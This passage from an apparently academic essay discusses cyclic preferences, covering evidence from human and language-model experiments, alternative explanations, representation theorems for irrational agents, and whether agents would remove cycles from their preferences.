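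Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a language model draws on several coherent rankings. They found that mixtures of up to five rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did, but they didn't compare mixtures with a theory that allows cyclic margins. Only 13 of the 60 sets of moral judgements that Wasson and colleagues collected were compatible with any mixture of rankings. Some of the other sets may have failed narrowly, because if a model always chooses a over b and b over c, even a 5 per cent chance of choosing c over a rules out every mixture.

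The factual questions are another reason not to read too much into these patterns. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the fitted mixture put Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. City populations can't form a cycle, so the inconsistency must come from confusion about the facts. Answers to moral questions could show a similar pattern without reflecting several value systems.

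### Other explanations of the same choices

Someone can make choices that look cyclic for at least five reasons other than a stable cycle of preferences.

| Explanation | How the apparent cycle arises | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | She has one ranking but sometimes picks the wrong option | Response times that establish every preference in the cycle |
| Several rankings | Her ranking varies between occasions | The whole cycle appears each time she makes all the choices together |
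| Incompleteness | She has no preference and picks arbitrarily | She will pay for every swap around the cycle |
| Context | Each alternative changes how she sees an option | The cycle remains when the descriptions include everything the context brings out |
| Changed preferences | She changes her mind between choices | She gives the same answers when she repeats the earlier choices |

None of this evidence would be conclusive by itself. Someone could change her mind and then change it back, or switch between rankings within a few minutes. A good experiment would collect several kinds of evidence from the same people.

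Cyclic preferences are hardest to distinguish from preferences that change with context. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, cite preference reversals as evidence that people habitually violate transitivity. In the standard example, someone chooses a safe bet over a risky one but puts a higher price on the risky one. This is a cycle if her prices and choices express the same preferences. But choosing a bet and pricing it are different tasks, and she may attend more to the size of the prize when naming a price.

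In other cases, the difference between context-dependent and cyclic preferences may be partly a matter of wording. The coffee drinker considers taste only when she can taste a difference, so we can call her preferences either context-dependent or cyclic. Either way, a descriptive theory has to predict what she will choose from each pair.

Preferences between propositions allow a further test, which would help to tell fixed margins from changing rankings. Suppose A and B exclude each other. Every coherent ranking that puts A above B also puts A above "A or B". Someone who switches between coherent rankings will therefore choose A over "A or B" exactly as often as she chooses A over B, unless she makes errors. If she instead has fixed margins and random errors, her margin for A over "A or B" is smaller than her margin for A over B, and half as large when A and B are equally probable. She should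 therefore choose A less reliably over "A or B" than over B. The test wouldn't show whether her margins are cyclic.

### The case for including cycles

The reader in the 2025 exchange wanted to describe agents who make themselves coherent. We can't use a theory limited to coherent agents to identify which preferences such an agent gave up, or to tell whether another way of becoming coherent would have changed the agent's preferences less.

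A theory that allows cycles is useful even to someone who doubts that they exist. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues could look for real cycles only because their model contains margins that need not be differences between utilities. In a model with utilities alone, any cycle in the data counts as error.

Economists already have such theories for gambles. One is regret theory. Another is the salience theory of Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in which people give more weight to states of the world where the payoffs contrast strongly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report a proof that a smooth version of salience theory is a special case of regret theory. For gambles whose outcomes are independent, this version is therefore a special case of Fishburn's SSB theory too.

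One participant in the 2025 exchange suggested something like prospect theory as a more realistic basis for preferences over propositions. That might help with the Allais preferences, but the modern version, cumulative prospect theory, gives each gamble a single value, so it can't represent a cycle.

The main argument against including cycles is that a theory already has to allow for errors and changing moods, which are common. If these explain nearly all the data, adding cyclic margins makes the theory harder to test and gains little. This worry is reasonable for models of language models, where option order alone has large effects. It is less convincing for the experiments with people, where response times suggest some cycles that errors and moods don't easily explain.

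### Theories of irrational agents

Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* aims to describe people whose beliefs break the laws of probability and who often fail to maximise expected utility. They may not notice that two propositions are equivalent, or may be less confident in a claim than in something that implies it. Bolker's theorem excludes such people because it treats equivalent propositions as the same object and always yields coherent probabilities.

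Elliott distinguishes preferences from utilities. Someone who prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, and is indifferent about everything else, has preferences, but it would make no sense to give P, Q and R overall utilities. The theorem avoids this problem by applying its axioms to only part of a person's preferences. The preferences in that part must be transitive, because the utilities the theorem assigns have to follow their order, but the rest can contain any cycles.

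This is useful for finding out what an inconsistent person believes. If the coffee drinker's preferences about money are consistent, we may be able to measure how likely she thinks rain is without first resolving her preferences about sugar. But the theorem leaves out the cycle, so it doesn't describe how she ranks the cups or what would happen if she tried to become consistent. Elliott suggests that utilities might still make sense locally, or relative to a context, where transitivity fails. This would fit the coffee drinker, who has a clear standard for each pair of cups.

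Meacham and Weisberg raise a more basic objection to deriving beliefs and utilities from preferences. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility. If he acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow kept his own preferences, a representation theorem would still assign him his old probabilities and utilities. So the theorem shows that an agent can be described as having certain probabilities and utilities, but not that these match her actual beliefs and desires.

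Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem fails as a hypothesis about how people actually think, because people don't satisfy its axioms, or even come close enough for expected utility to be the best available theory. People's preferences also have causes besides their beliefs and desires. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk.

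If we instead defined beliefs and utilities as whatever the theorem assigns, people who violate the axioms would have neither. That is hard to accept, because the coffee drinker can think that rain is likely even if her preferences about sugar violate the axioms.

If Meacham and Weisberg are right, losing the probabilities when we drop transitivity is less serious than it seemed, because even coherent preferences were never a complete guide to belief. This is a reason to seek separate evidence of an agent's beliefs, such as what she says and how she responds to new information. Their argument also implies that a new representation theorem for cyclic agents could describe an agent's choices compactly and accurately without describing her reasoning.

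### Value refinement without cycles

London and Mohseni come closest to a Jeffrey–Bolker model of an agent who works on her own values. In their model, the agent distinguishes two ways of carrying out an act, which she may value differently. She doesn't know beforehand how she will value them, but she has expectations about it.

A reflection principle requires the value she now gives an act to equal the value she expects to give it after refinement. Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5 and fighting over it at 4. She expects to discover two equally likely ways of dividing it, one worth 8 and the other worth 2, so dividing is still worth 5 on average. Once she can tell them apart, she can choose the one worth 8, so refinement gains her 3. London and Mohseni prove that costless refinement has positive expected value under fairly general conditions.

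London and Mohseni's result doesn't cover an agent who starts with cyclic preferences, because they assume Bolker's ordering axiom, which rules out cycles. They also measure the gain from refinement by comparing the best act before it with the best act after it, and an agent whose options form a cycle may have no best act.

Nor can we simply replace utilities with margins. The coffee drinker's present margins around the cycle add up to 3, but a coherent agent's add up to zero. If she expects to become coherent, she must therefore expect at least one of her preferences to weaken or reverse, so her present margins can't all equal the margins she expects to have afterwards.

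An agent who expects her preferences to stop being cyclic therefore can't satisfy this version of the reflection principle. London and Mohseni's agent can regard refinement as learning more about values she already has, whereas the coffee drinker has to accept a foreseeable change in her preferences. A theory of how agents become coherent would need to explain when such a change is reasonable.

### Would an agent remove its own cycles?

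The money pump gives an agent one reason to change her preferences. If the professor could give up her preference for C over A, she could refuse all three offers in the upfront pump and keep A for free, which would be an improvement by her present preferences.

But some repairs would leave her with something she now likes less than A⁻, such as changing her preferences so that she settled on B. And if no trader is threatening her, she may be unable to choose among the repairs. Suppose she can become someone who settles on A, someone who settles on B, or someone who settles on C, and she cares only about which contract she gets. She then prefers the first change to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so her preferences among the repairs form the same cycle as her preferences among the contracts.

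If she has SSB preferences, she could choose the unbeaten lottery among the three repairs. No such lottery exists if her preferences satisfy independence instead. She could still pick a repair arbitrarily, but her preferences would not determine which one.

An agent may also avoid losses without becoming coherent. People can refuse to trade with someone they distrust, or stop after a few rounds. *There are no coherence theorems* suggests that the assumptions behind money-pump arguments may be false. If they are, an agent may lose nothing by keeping her cyclic preferences, whereas changing them takes effort.

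The experiments provide little evidence about whether agents remove cycles from their preferences once they notice them. Adults still show cycles after years of making choices, but nobody in these experiments was trying to exploit them, so they had little reason to change. More capable language models have fewer cycles in the data of Mazeika and colleagues, but this compares different models, so it doesn't show that any model noticed a cycle and removed it. A better test would follow one agent over time, show it what it loses because of its cycle, and record which preference it gives up.
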